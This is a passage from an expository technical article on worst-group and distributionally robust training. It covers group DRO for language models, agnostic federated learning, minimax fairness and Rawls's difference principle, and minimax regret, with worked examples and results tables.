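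A group that the developer has overlooked may end up worse off than under average training. In the earlier example, the right number is 0 for A and 2 for B. If a third group has a right number of −1 and is too small to affect the average, moving from the average solution of 0.2 to the robust solution of 1 raises that group's loss from 1.44 to 4. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, prove more generally that any population with at least two groups contains a group for which, if it is omitted, either average training is already optimal for the remaining groups or some solution to the robust objective is worse than average training for the omitted group. They don't claim that every omitted group suffers.

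Rough group labels can still be useful. Sagawa and colleagues repeated the CelebA experiment with "wearing lipstick" in place of gender and added four irrelevant features, such as smiling, which produced 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy on the original four groups was 78.9 percent, compared with 86.7 percent using the correct labels and 37.8 percent when training to minimize average loss.

Other methods need few or no group labels. Gourabathina and colleagues correct a trained model in the directions where it gives the right answer too little probability. Their method uses no group labels and had the highest worst-group accuracy on five of seven datasets. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (Shen, Lin and Wang, 2026) reports a method that uses group labels for 15 percent of the CelebA validation data. It scored 76.7 percent on a hard version of CelebA, compared with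 25.0 percent for training on the average loss.

Shen and colleagues built harder tests because rival methods now perform about equally well on the original ones. In their version of CelebA, the blond men in the training data wear no glasses and those in the test data all do. Group DRO, even with every label, reaches only 59.2 percent accuracy on the worst group, because it hedges against changes in how common each group is but not against changes within a group. Konti and colleagues add hedging against changes within each group. Shen and colleagues do this too, and use validation data to set how much protection each group gets, which raises worst-group accuracy to 82.8 percent. On a similarly altered CivilComments, a variant of their method raises worst-group accuracy from 34.8 to 59.5 percent, but average accuracy falls from 87.8 to 78.5 percent.

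### Language models

Memorization is probably less of a problem for group DRO when training large language models. Text rarely has only one possible next word, so the loss can't normally fall to zero for every group, and developers often show a model each example only once in the later stages of training. Group DRO can then still use the training losses to set the group weights.

The groups in this work are seldom groups of people. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) groups problems by difficulty. *RobustDebias* (2026), which aims to reduce social bias, groups sentences by features such as gendered language or religious terms. A model could perform equally well on all these groups of sentences and still serve some users badly.

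*Dynamic Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust LLM Post-Training* (Zang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested worst-group training on language models with up to 9 billion parameters, treating data sources such as mathematics, code and multilingual text as the groups. At each step, the method trains on the source with the highest recent loss, plus a bonus for sources it hasn't checked recently. The baseline picks sources uniformly at random, which amounts to balancing. In six main experiments, accuracy on the worst source or test rose by 1.4 to 7.0 percentage points. Average accuracy rose in three and fell in the other three, by at most 1.5 points. Over three runs of one model, the worst-source gain was 2.6 ± 1.0 points. These gains are far smaller than those on CelebA, though the baseline is also stronger.

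The worst source changed 20 to 41 times per 1,000 steps on average, depending on the kind of training. Such frequent changes can cause trouble for exponential updates like the one in group DRO, because a group's weight reflects all its past losses, so a group that has caught up keeps its extra weight for a while. The same lag made θ overshoot in the worked example. In one of Zang and colleagues' experiments, visual puzzles started out easier for the model than arithmetic puzzles and later became harder. A method that added up past results kept favoring arithmetic well after the switch, while their method, which gradually discounts old losses, changed over soon afterward.

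## Federated learning when the future mix of users is unknown

Standard group DRO needs all the training data in one place. Federated learning trains a shared model while the data stay with the clients, which may be phones, companies or hospitals. *FedeRage* (Rahimi and Kalogerias, 2026) describes the usual procedure, called federated averaging. In each round, a central server sends the current model to the clients, and each client trains its copy for a few steps on its own data. Some of the clients then send their updated parameters back to the server, which averages them.

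The clients that reply may be a poor sample of the people who will use the model, since phones often take part only while they are charging or online. Rahimi and Kalogerias show that plain averaging in effect weights each client by how often it takes part, a frequency the server usually doesn't know. In one of their examples, three clients each take part with probability 0.3 and two with probability 0.05. The two rare clients are 40 percent of the total but get 10 percent of the weight if one client replies per round.

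Mohri and colleagues proposed agnostic federated learning to deal with this mismatch. It uses the worst-case objective of group DRO, with clients as the groups, but the admissible set can be any subset of the weightings. A developer who expects business users to make up 10 to 30 percent of the total can therefore restrict the set to weightings in that range. A softer version, for developers who can assign a probability to each weighting, adds the logarithm of that probability to the loss, so an unlikely weighting becomes the worst case only if its loss is much higher.

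### A gap that more data cannot close

More data wouldn't make pooled training safe. Mohri and colleagues prove this with two clients that have equal amounts of data. Every example has the same input, so the model only has to give a probability that the answer is 1 rather than 0. The answer is always 1 for the first client, but only half the time for the second.

Three quarters of the answers in the pooled data are 1, so pooled training predicts 1 with probability 3/4. Client 1's log loss is then log(4/3), or 0.288, and Client 2's is ½ log 4 + ½ log(4/3) = log(4/√3), or 0.837.

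Agnostic training produces a probability of 1/2, which gives both clients a loss of log 2, or 0.693. No model has a lower worst-case loss, because client 2's answers are a coin toss, for which log 2 is the lowest achievable loss. The gap between the two worst-case losses is log(4/√3) − log 2 = log(2/√3), or about 0.144. The calculation uses the true probabilities, so the gap is the same however many examples the clients have.

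The gap grows if client 2 has less of the data. With a 10 percent share, pooled training gives a probability of 0.95, and client 2's loss is 0.83 above the best possible.

In this example, though, hedging raises client 1's loss by 0.405 and lowers client 2's by only 0.144 when the two have equal amounts of data. The proof shows that pooled training can be wrong for some future mixes of users, but it doesn't show that those mixes are likely.

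### Skewness and the price of a wide set

Hedging also makes a model's training results less reliable as a guide to how it will do on new data, since a wide admissible set can put a lot of weight on a group with few examples. Mohri and colleagues measure this with a quantity called skewness. If q₁, q₂ up to qₚ are the groups' shares of the training examples, the skewness of an admissible set is the largest value of

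s = λ₁²/q₁ + λ₂²/q₂ + … + λₚ²/qₚ

for any weighting λ in the set. It equals 1 when the only admissible weighting matches the sample shares, and rises as the weightings move away from them.

The formula follows from how random errors add up. The variance of an average over n examples is proportional to 1/n, so the variance of the weighted sum is proportional to λ₁²/m₁ + λ₂²/m₂ + …, where m₁, m₂, … are the numbers of examples in each group. This sum equals s/m, where m is the total number of examples. Estimating the loss under the least convenient weighting is therefore about as hard as estimating an ordinary average from m/s examples.

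The generalization bound, which limits how far the true loss can exceed the training loss, contains the term

M √(s log(N/δ) / 2m).

Here M is the largest possible loss, N is the number of weightings needed to cover the admissible set closely, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. Another term in the bound, for the flexibility of the model, also grows with √s in standard cases.

The table applies the formula to Adult, a census dataset in which 413 of 32,561 people hold doctorates. Each set lets the weight on doctorate holders range from zero up to a cap, and the table shows how quickly the margin of error grows as the cap rises. The last column gives √s, the factor by which skewness alone widens that margin.

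| Weight on doctorate holders | Skewness | Effective sample | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at their share, 0.013 | 1.0 | 32,561 | × 1.0 |
| Up to 0.1 | 1.6 | about 20,200 | × 1.3 |
| Up to 0.25 | 5.5 | about 5,900 | × 2.3 |
| Up to 0.5 | 20.0 | about 1,600 | × 4.5 |
| Up to 1 | 78.8 | 413 | × 8.9 |

A cap of 0.1 lets doctorate holders count for nearly eight times their share of the data but increases the margin of error by only about 27 percent. With no cap, data from the other 32,148 people does not strengthen the guarantee.

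The risk with a narrow set is that the real mix of users may fall outside it. Mohri and colleagues show that the guarantee then loosens by at most M times the distance from the real mix to the nearest mix in the set. If the cap is 0.1 and doctorate holders turn out to be 30 percent of users, each group's weight is off by 0.2, so the distance is 0.4 and the guarantee could loosen by 0.4M. As a compromise, their training method subtracts a penalty from each weighting's loss that grows with the weighting's skewness, so a weighting far from the sample shares becomes the worst case only if its loss is high enough to outweigh the penalty.

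Hedging has a smaller downside for developers who can collect more data from whichever group needs it. Theorists study this as multi-distribution learning, which *Towards Fundamental Limits for Active Multi-distribution Learning* (Zhang, 2025) defines in terms of a model's error on the worst of k distributions. According to *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning* (2026), roughly (d + k)/ε² examples are enough and no method can do much better, where d measures the flexibility of the models and ε is the margin of error. Learning each distribution separately would take roughly kd/ε² examples. With d = 1,000 and k = 100, learning them together takes roughly 1,100/ε² examples instead of 100,000/ε². A company that can only use the data already on phones is closer to the census case.

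### Doctorate holders in the census data

Mohri and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They treated people with and without doctorates as two groups and used the full set of weightings. The table gives percent accuracy on new examples, averaged over 50 runs.

| Training | Doctorate holders | Everyone else | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
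| Doctorate holders only | 73.58 | 53.12 | 53.35 |
| Everyone else only | 69.46 | 82.29 | 82.15 |
| Pooled | 69.61 | 82.24 | 82.10 |
| Agnostic | 71.53 | 80.20 | 80.10 |

The pooled model is almost identical to one trained without any data from doctorate holders. Agnostic training raised accuracy on the worse-served group from 69.6 to 71.5 percent but lowered overall accuracy from 82.1 to 80.1 percent.

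The two changes are similar in size but affect very different numbers of people. Among 10,000 people with the same mix as the training data, about 127 hold a doctorate. The agnostic model would make about two fewer mistakes on them than the pooled model, and about 200 more on everyone else. It is more accurate overall only if doctorate holders get more than about 51 percent of the weight. If everyone agrees that doctorate holders should get at most 10 percent, the pooled model is better under every weighting within that limit. A model trained for only those weightings might do better than both, but the experiment didn't include one.

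Hedging doesn't always lower overall accuracy. In another experiment, a classifier had to tell apart pictures of shirts, pullovers and T-shirts. Agnostic training raised accuracy on shirts, the hardest class, from 71.2 to 74.5 percent, and overall accuracy from 81.8 to 82.3 percent.

### From a few clients to millions

The original method suits settings with a few large clients, such as companies. Ro, Chen and colleagues note in *Communication-Efficient Agnostic Federated Averaging* (2021) that a phone typically holds only a few hundred examples. If every phone is its own group and every weighting is allowed, the effective sample size is the number of examples on the phone with the least data, however many phones take part.

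Ro and colleagues therefore pool clients into a few larger groups. The groups can be types of data, such as emails and messages, in which case one phone can hold examples from several groups. They can also be sets of phones, such as all those in one region. Mohri and colleagues had suggested clustering clients with similar data, and said the ideal group is both large and fairly uniform. These aims conflict, because merging clusters adds examples but makes a group more varied. If each phone's data is a mixture of the groups' data, no phone can have a higher expected loss than the worst group. But people within one region write differently, so that guarantee may not hold for an individual.

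In each round of the algorithm, the server sends the model and a scaling factor for each group to a random set of phones. Each phone trains on its own data and returns its new parameters, along with its total loss and number of examples for each group. The server averages the parameters and then updates the group weights exponentially, as in group DRO. Encryption can hide individual phones' reports so the server can read only the totals. With three groups, the extra traffic is 12 numbers per phone per round, which is negligible next to a model that may have millions of parameters.

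Google researchers ran this algorithm on 1.5 million phones to train a Spanish keyboard model. The three groups were users in Argentina, in the United States and in some other Latin American countries. The table shows perplexity, where lower is better.

| Training | Argentina | Other Latin America | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 56.0 | 50.5 | 44.2 |
| Argentina only | 55.0 | 62.2 | 52.8 |
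| Agnostic | 53.4 | 60.6 | 52.2 |

The algorithm is meant to lower the worst region's perplexity, but that rose from 56.0 with pooled training to 60.6. Ro and colleagues present the result as a success because perplexity fell in Argentina, the hardest region for the pooled model. The results resemble those of training on Argentina alone, so the weights may have stayed on Argentina after the other countries had become the worst served.

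The other experiments turned out better. On handwriting from high-school students and census workers, worst-group accuracy rose from 82.6 to 84.9 percent, and accuracy on the larger group fell by only 1.4 points. On posts from Stack Overflow, a programming forum, the worst perplexity fell only from 53.1 to 52.7, while perplexity on questions rose much more, from 43.4 to 52.7.

### Fewer messages, different weights

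Sending models back and forth is slow, so clients usually take several training steps between messages. Sharma, Panda and Joshi (2023), in *Federated Minimax Optimization with Client Heterogeneity*, show that clients that take more steps get more weight, which can change what the system learns. If two clients should count equally but one takes two steps per round and the other five, plain averaging gives them weights of 2/7 and 5/7. Dividing each client's update by its number of steps makes their weights equal again. For problems like agnostic training of neural networks, their analysis also reduces the number of rounds needed to reach a margin of error ε from the order of 1/ε⁷ to 1/ε⁴.

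Even when clients take equal numbers of steps, each one still drifts toward the best solution for its own data. *A Communication-efficient Algorithm with Linear Convergence for Federated Minimax Learning* (Sun and Wei, 2022) corrects every local step by the difference between the client's slope and the average slope across clients. This removes the error caused by drift but roughly doubles the traffic per round. The paper's proof of fast convergence requires the objective to curve in the weights, so it doesn't cover the basic agnostic objective, which is linear in them.

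Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Communication-Efficient Distributionally Robust Federated Averaging with Multi-Source Data*, work out the trade-off between communication and the error bound for a method in which only some clients take part in each round. With 6,561 training steps, communicating after every third step cuts the number of rounds to 2,187 but, leaving constants aside, triples the error bound.

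### Recent tests

Liu and colleagues also hedge against the chance that a client's few examples are unrepresentative of its data. They tested this in a simulation with six clients, each a market at a different stage of maturity. The youngest market supplied 60 percent of the 1,000 training examples and the oldest 2.5 percent, and these shares were reversed at deployment. By the formula above, that reversal has a skewness of about 15, so the effective sample is about 66 examples.

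When every client took part, the mean squared error was 0.0352 for pooled training, 0.0148 for agnostic training and 0.0136 for the new method. Hedging over the mix of clients therefore produced nearly all of the improvement. The new method's gain of 0.0012 over agnostic training is smaller than the spread between repetitions, about 0.002. When the mix didn't change, pooled training had the lowest error, and the new method became the most accurate only once the mix had moved about halfway toward the reversed one.

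The choice of starting model also affects how the worst client fares. *When More Parameters Hurt* (2026) reports that pretrained models can widen the gap between the average client and the worst one when clients' data differ extremely, though the experiments used a single random seed. *Perplexity Predicts Protection* (2026) reports that pretrained models suited to the clients' kind of text helped the worst client under ordinary averaging, even when clients were very different, but that the effect reversed when each client trained alone.

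Results from tests in which every client always takes part may not carry over to real phones. *Conflict, Feasibility, Faithfulness, Displacement* (2026) tested a related method that reweights clients' updates in each round. On one image-recognition task with 20 clients, the method raised accuracy by 0.92 percentage points when all 20 took part in every round. When only a random half took part, the gain was 0.04 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

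Rahimi and Kalogerias point out that agnostic federated learning likewise assumes that the server can reach every client and set its weight. Their method, FedeRage, doesn't require this. Each client keeps an estimate of the threshold for the worst fraction α of all losses, and gives extra weight to batches of examples with losses above it. The server averages these estimates along with the models, so each client sends only one extra number.

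In its strongest form, the method hedges over every mix that gives no batch more than 1/α times its usual weight. With α = 0.2, a client that has a weight of 0.05 because it rarely takes part can be given a weight of up to 0.25. The server doesn't need information about how often each client takes part. But a client that never replies has a usual weight of zero, so the method can't give it any weight.

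## Minimax fairness between groups

So far, the reason to seek a low worst-group loss has been uncertainty about the mix of users. Some researchers would seek a low worst-group loss even if they knew the mix exactly, because they think it is unfair to improve a model for most people at the expense of the group it serves worst. A model is minimax fair if no available model has a lower worst-group loss.

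Equality is a more common standard than minimax fairness in research on fair machine learning. It requires every group to have the same error rate, or the same rate of one kind of error. Minimax fairness allows a gap of any size between groups, as long as closing it wouldn't help the worst-served group.

### Levelling down

In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) imagine a system that predicts who will develop lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it misses 30 percent of cases among Black patients and 10 percent among white patients. The developers flag more borderline Black patients as high risk, which lowers the miss rate for Black patients to 20 percent, and stop when further flagging would cause too many false alarms. They can still close the remaining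 gap by flagging fewer white patients.

| Model | Missed, white patients | Missed, Black patients | Gap | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10% | 30% | 20 | 30% |
| Improved | 10% | 20% | 10 | 20% |
| Equalized | 20% | 20% | 0 | 20% |

The last step doubles the number of cancers missed in white patients and catches no more in Black patients. Philosophers call this levelling down.

It happens because groups can be equal at any level. Developers usually pick the most accurate model that comes close enough to equality. Changing a model's least confident predictions reduces accuracy the least, and both groups have some of these, so the most accurate way to close a gap is to raise one group's rate and lower the other's. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran example code from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, and found this pattern in both. A loss for one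 group can be unavoidable if another is to gain, but developers often report only the gap, which doesn't show whether anybody lost.

The objection to levelling down is strongest for something like a diagnosis, which is valuable to a patient no matter how well the system serves others. It is weaker when people compete for the same jobs, because one group's advantage can then directly harm another.

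Minimax fairness never requires levelling down. *Minimax Group Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2021) gives a short proof. If a model has the same error g for every group, a minimax model's worst-group error can't be higher than g, so none of its groups has an error above g. But minimax fairness alone doesn't rule out levelling down. In the table, the improved and equalized models both have a worst-group rate of 20 percent.

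### Adding Pareto optimality

*Minimax Pareto Fairness* (Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro, 2020) breaks such ties by choosing the Pareto-optimal model with the lowest worst-group loss. This excludes the equalized model, because the improved one is better for white patients and no worse for Black patients. A Pareto-optimal model with equal losses is also minimax fair, so the two standards conflict only when every equal-loss model could be improved for one group without harming another.

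The algorithm searches for the group weighting that minimizes the worst-group loss. It trains a model on a weighted sum of group losses and identifies the groups whose loss is at least as high as the lowest worst-group loss found so far. It then shifts weight toward those groups and retrains. The method relies on convexity, which ensures that every Pareto-optimal model minimizes some weighted sum of the group losses.

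The largest effect came from hospital records, where the task was to predict from clinical notes whether patients in intensive care would die. Martinez and colleagues divided the patients into eight groups by age, ethnicity and whether they died. The table shows percent accuracy on new patients.

| Training | Average | Worst group | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 89.5 | 19.0 | 80.5 |
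| Equal sampling of groups | 79.4 | 66.8 | 22.6 |
| Minimax Pareto | 76.2 | 72.6 | 17.1 |
| Minimax Pareto, then equalized | 72.4 | 72.0 | 11.4 |

The last row is an example of levelling down on real data. Equalizing narrowed the gap, but it lowered average accuracy by 3.8 points and did not help the worst group.

The gain from 19.0 to 72.6 percent is weaker evidence of fairness between kinds of people. Martinez and colleagues included the outcome in the groups because ordinary training did badly on patients who died, so much of the gain probably comes from missing fewer deaths. In a second experiment, on images of skin lesions, the groups were the seven diagnoses. The method did little when the groups were men and women. On census data, a simple classifier's accuracy at predicting income rose from 80.5 to 81.0 percent for men and fell from 92.3 to 91.9 percent for women, changes about as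 large as the variation between runs.

### The curve between total and worst-group error

Diana and colleagues find minimax models by updating group weights exponentially, as group DRO does, but they train a new model to completion in every round. The final predictor chooses at random among the models from all rounds. With K groups and errors between 0 and 1, its worst-group error is within ε of the lowest possible after ln K / (2ε²) rounds. Four groups and a margin of 0.01 would take about 6,900 rounds. The proof assumes that each round finds the best model for the current group weights, which is realistic for linear regression but not for most classifiers.

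A second algorithm lets developers stop short of the minimax model. It minimizes total error while keeping every group's error at or below a cap, γ. The lowest workable γ is the minimax value. Raising γ above the worst-group error of the model with the lowest total error has no effect. Running the algorithm for values in this range traces a curve of the best available trade-offs between total error and worst-group error.

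One of their datasets covers 4,904 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and the task is to predict who will be arrested again within two years. False positives are the concern because wrongly predicting another arrest could keep somebody in jail. The model with the lowest total error has a false positive rate of about 37 percent in its worst group. Never predicting another arrest brings that rate to zero but raises total error to 44 percent. Capping the worst group's rate at 5 percent gives a total error of 39 percent. Pure minimax is not useful for false positives, since a model that ignores its input can reach the minimum.

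On the same data, Diana and colleagues compared minimax training with an algorithm that equalizes overall error across groups defined by race and sex. The minimax model's group errors ranged from 0.295 to about 0.325. The equalized model's group errors were all between 0.38 and 0.39, so equalizing made every group worse off. Part of that difference may arise because neither algorithm is sure to find the best classifier. A cleaner comparison used linear regression to predict bicycle rentals in Seoul, with the seasons as groups. Equalizing raised the errors for autumn and winter to the minimax value and left those for spring and summer unchanged. Both comparisons measured error on the training data.

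### When ordinary training is already minimax fair

Later work found that minimizing average loss often serves the worst-off group as well as minimax training does. In *When do Minimax-fair Learning and Empirical Risk Minimization Coincide?*, Singh, Kleindessner and colleagues (2023) prove that this happens when a model can tell from its input which group a person belongs to and is flexible enough to apply a separate rule to each group. If a better rule existed for one group, switching to it would lower the average loss without affecting the other groups. A model that minimizes average loss must therefore already use the best rule for every group, so minimax training cannot improve on it for the worst-off group.

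They tested five kinds of model on 36 datasets, comparing ordinary training with the minimax algorithm of Diana and colleagues. For all five, they could rule out that ordinary training's worst-group accuracy on new data was, on average, a percentage point or more below minimax training's. With log loss instead of accuracy, they could rule out a disadvantage of 0.01 for only three. The comparison somewhat favors ordinary training, because the minimax algorithm worked poorly with neural networks and produced some very inaccurate ones.

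The proof also helps explain the earlier results. With the hospital groups, a model can't tell in advance whether a patient belongs to the group that will die, so it has to trade missed deaths against false alarms. Singh and colleagues, by contrast, gave every model each person's group as an input. Diana and colleagues note that using a person's group to make predictions is illegal in some areas, such as credit and insurance. Minimax training needs group labels only during training, so it may still help in those areas if the other inputs don't reveal the group.

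### Rawls's argument

The usual philosophical support for minimax fairness is Rawls's difference principle, which allows social and economic inequalities only if they work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. In his theory, equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity come first. Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, gives an argument for the principle that doesn't depend on uncertainty:

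1. Nobody deserves their natural talents or the social position in which they start life.
2. Everyone's well-being depends on cooperation, and people can expect others to cooperate willingly only on reasonable terms.
3. If one group is more fortunate than another, society can't maximize both groups' prospects. It clearly shouldn't maximize those of the more fortunate, so it must maximize either those of the less fortunate or a weighted average.
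4. A weighted average treats gains to the more fortunate as valuable in themselves, which favors people whom luck has already favored.
5. Society should therefore maximize the prospects of the less fortunate.

The argument depends mostly on its fourth step. A critic can reply that a gain has value whoever receives it, and that a weighted average can still count the less fortunate for much more. This reply is especially strong in medicine, because a missed cancer is just as bad for a patient whose group has a low error rate.

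The argument is also weaker for classifiers than for societies. Rawls applies the principle to a society's basic institutions and to people's lifetime prospects, which he measures by goods such as income and authority. The group with the most errors in one classifier may be well off in every other way. In the census data, ordinary training is less accurate for men than for women, so a minimax objective gives priority to men. In the census experiment by Mohri and colleagues, it gave priority to people with doctorates.

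Another difference is that lower error for one group of users seldom helps another, except where a model learns something from one group's data that carries over. Rawls, by contrast, expects the better prospects of entrepreneurs, for example, to encourage work that also benefits unskilled laborers. Error rates also may not be comparable across groups in the way his principle requires. Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, identify minimizing worst-group loss with a Rawlsian solution to bargaining between groups, but object that this objective treats a unit of loss as equally important for every group, even when some groups are harder to predict.

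Rawls also argues from uncertainty, by asking which principles people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society. It makes sense for them to choose by the worst case partly because the alternatives might be intolerable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Original Position* points out that this reason fails against an alternative that protects basic liberties and opportunities and guarantees everyone an adequate minimum. The counterpart in machine learning is to minimize average error with a cap, like γ, on every group's error. Mittelstadt and colleagues recommend something similar, a minimum acceptable rate for every group. If the cap is low enough for whoever ends up in the worst group to accept, the argument from uncertainty gives no reason to go further and minimize the worst-group error.

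### Ties, pennies and billions

An objective that depends only on the worst group's result can't distinguish between models that match on that result, however much they differ in how they treat everyone else. *Pessimistic Evaluation* (2024) found that 83 percent of entries in a competition between search systems tied when scored by their worst result.

Pareto optimality doesn't break every tie between models with the same worst-group error. If one model has error rates of 20, 18 and 4 percent for three groups and another has 20, 12 and 11 percent, each is better for one group. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (2021) extends the minimax rule by minimizing the highest group error, then the second highest among the models that remain, and so on, which selects the second model. Rawls describes the same extension but expects it to be unnecessary, because a large benefit to the better-off can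 usually be turned into some benefit for the worst-off. Developers have no general way to turn one group's accuracy into another's, so they need the extension more than he thought societies would.

It still does not resolve near-ties. If the second model's worst-group error were 20.01 percent, the rule would choose the first, even though one group's error would be six points higher than under the second. Rawls considers a monetary version of this objection, that it seems extraordinary for the justice of giving the better-off another billion dollars to depend on whether the worst-off gain or lose a penny.

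He replies that such choices don't arise in practice, because equal liberties, open careers and a competitive economy keep inequalities moderate, and the gains of the better-off mostly pay for things that help others. This reasoning doesn't apply to classifiers, which have no such institutions. In the doctorate example, worst-case training added far more errors among other people than it avoided among doctorate holders.

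Singh and colleagues showed that the trade-off often disappears when a flexible model is given each person's group. Where it remains, developers can loosen the cap or use an objective that gives the worst-off group strong but limited priority.

### Drawing the groups

Minimax fairness protects groups, not individuals. *From Utilitarian to Rawlsian Designs for Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) describes the usual objective as Rawlsian between groups and utilitarian within them, because it averages the losses inside each group. The way a developer draws the groups can therefore hide a badly served minority. Suppose there are two races and two sexes, with equal numbers in each combination, and these error rates:

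| | Men | Women | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race A | 10% | 40% | 25% |
| Race B | 40% | 10% | 25% |
| Average | 25% | 25% | 25% |

The model's error rates are equal when measured by race alone or by sex alone, but half the people have four times the error rate of the other half. Researchers call this fairness gerrymandering.

Rawls faced the same difficulty. He admits that any definition of the least favored group is somewhat arbitrary, and suggests either everyone with about the income and wealth of an unskilled worker or less, or everyone with less than half the median. He narrows the choice by defining groups by where people start in life, including fixed characteristics such as race and sex when basic rights depend on them. Dairy farmers and wheat farmers don't count as separate groups, because people enter such positions voluntarily. This principle would rule out many arbitrary groupings,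 but it leaves open how finely to divide the remaining groups.

Diana and colleagues' method allows groups to overlap, so a developer can protect women, members of race A, and women of race A at once. But finer groups contain fewer people, so their measured error rates are less reliable. Martinez and colleagues had this problem with only two groups, in a dataset of 1,000 German credit applicants, 30 percent of them women. With ordinary training, accuracy for women had a standard deviation of 7.3 points across five random splits of the data, while the best and worst of the seven methods they compared differed by only 4.7 points.

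## Worst-case loss and worst-case regret

A group can have a high loss because the model fits it badly, or because no model could do much better. Minimizing the worst-group loss treats both cases alike. In the two-client example by Mohri and colleagues, agnostic training makes the best possible prediction for the client whose answers are coin tosses. It leaves the other client, whose answers are perfectly predictable, with a loss of 0.693, although another model could reduce that loss to zero.

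Słowik and Bottou (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias*, describe a more practical case, in which one group's data come from bad cameras. That group's loss stays high whatever the developer does, so worst-case training amounts to training for that group alone. This helps the group only a little and can make everyone else's results nearly as bad. Mo, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Sub-populations*, warn that the same thing happens whenever one group's data are much noisier than the rest.

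### Measuring from each group's best result

Regret leaves out the part of a loss that no available model could avoid. If Lᵢ(a) is model a's loss for group i, its regret for that group is

Lᵢ(a) − min over b of Lᵢ(b),

where b can be any available model. Regret under a weighting λ has the same form, with the weighted sum of losses in place of Lᵢ, so the comparison is with the best model for that mix of groups. Minimax regret selects the model whose largest regret over the admissible set is smallest. The statistician Leonard Savage discussed the idea in 1951, and Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, proposed it as a training objective.

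They illustrate it with two groups and a model that predicts one number for everyone. The right answer is always 0.1 in group 1, and is 0 or 1 with equal probability in group 2. The loss is squared error, and the model can choose between only two predictions.

| Prediction | Group 1 loss | Group 2 loss | Worst loss | Group 1 regret | Group 2 regret | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
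| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 |

Worst-case loss selects 0.6, which lowers group 2's loss by 0.03 and raises group 1's by 0.21. Worst-case regret selects 0.3. Group 2's loss is at least 0.25 for any prediction, and that fixed amount is enough to make group 2 the worst-off group under both options.

The contrast is sharper if the model can predict any number f. Group 1's loss is then (f − 0.1)² and group 2's is 0.25 + (f − 0.5)². Minimizing worst-case loss gives f = 0.5, the ideal prediction for group 2. Group 1's loss there is only 0.16, below group 2's 0.25, so group 1 has no influence on the result. Worst-case regret leaves out the 0.25 in group 2's loss, and minimizing it gives f = 0.3, halfway between the groups' averages, where each group has a regret of 0.04.

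Minimizing worst-case regret for the two clients gives a probability of 0.8, at which each has a regret of 0.223. Pooled training gives 0.75, much closer to 0.8 than the 0.5 that agnostic training gives.

### An option nobody chooses

Minimizing worst-case regret can also lead to the less sensible choice, as Agarwal and Zhang show with three models. One of their losses is just over 0.5, entered in the table as 0.51.

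| Model | Group 1 loss | Group 2 loss | Worst loss | Worst regret | Worst regret without X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.60 | – |
| Y | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Z | 0.51 | 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.01 |

Z looks clearly better than Y, since it is 0.5 better for group 2 and only 0.01 worse for group 1. Minimizing worst-case loss selects Z, but minimizing worst-case regret selects Y. This is because X gives group 1 a loss of zero, so group 1's regret equals its full loss, which is slightly lower under Y than under Z.

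Deleting X changes the model with the lowest worst-case regret from Y to Z. The best remaining loss for group 1 is 0.5, so Z's regret for that group falls from 0.51 to 0.01, while Y still has a regret of 0.5 for group 2. The choice changes even though Y and Z are the same as before and neither objective would have selected X, because regret depends on the whole set of available models.

Group 1 gives up almost the same amount under Y as under Z. So although a defender of regret could reply that X is relevant because it shows how much group 1 gives up, that sacrifice is a poor reason to impose a large loss on group 2. Agarwal and Zhang add that such cases can arise in practice when the best models for different groups differ greatly, possibly because each has overfitted its own group's data. X could be a specialist that has merely memorized one group's examples.

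A narrower admissible set prevents this mistake. Y beats Z only if group 1 gets more than 98 percent of the weight. If everyone rules out weights that high, Z has the lower weighted loss under every admissible weighting. For any given weighting, regret subtracts the same number from both models' losses, so Z also has the lower worst-case regret. More generally, minimax regret never reverses a ranking that holds under every admissible weighting.

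### Why the corners are enough

Worst-case regret, like worst-case loss, can be found by checking only the corners of the admissible set, even though the set usually contains infinitely many weightings. Suppose one weighting lies halfway between two others. The best model at the halfway point has a weighted loss there equal to the average of its weighted losses at the two ends, and each of those is at least the lowest loss achievable at that end. The lowest achievable loss at the halfway point is therefore at least the average of the lowest achievable losses at the ends. A model's regret is its own weighted loss minus the lowest achievable loss. Since its own weighted loss changes linearly with the weights, its regret at the halfway point is at most the average of its regrets at the ends. Regret is thus convex in the weights, and a convex function on a set with flat sides reaches its maximum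 at a corner.

In the language experiment by Mohri and colleagues, the pooled model's regret is 0.024 when conversations get all the weight. It falls to zero wherever that model is the best of the four, and rises to 0.144 when documents get all the weight. Over the full set of weights, a model's worst-case regret is therefore the larger of its two group regrets.

| Model | Documents, regret | Conversations, regret | Worst log loss | Worst regret |
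|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document-only | 0 | 2.312 | 6.423 | 2.312 |
| Conversation-only | 2.607 | 0 | 7.038 | 2.607 |
| Pooled | 0.144 | 0.024 | 4.575 | 0.144 |
| Robust | 0.028 | 0.252 | 4.458 | 0.252 |

The robust model has the lower worst-case loss, but the pooled model has the lower worst-case regret. The robust model lowers its worst-case loss by doing better on documents, which have a higher loss than conversations even under their own specialist. Most of that loss is unavoidable with these four models, so regret excludes it, and the robust model's regret is larger on conversations, where it performs poorly.

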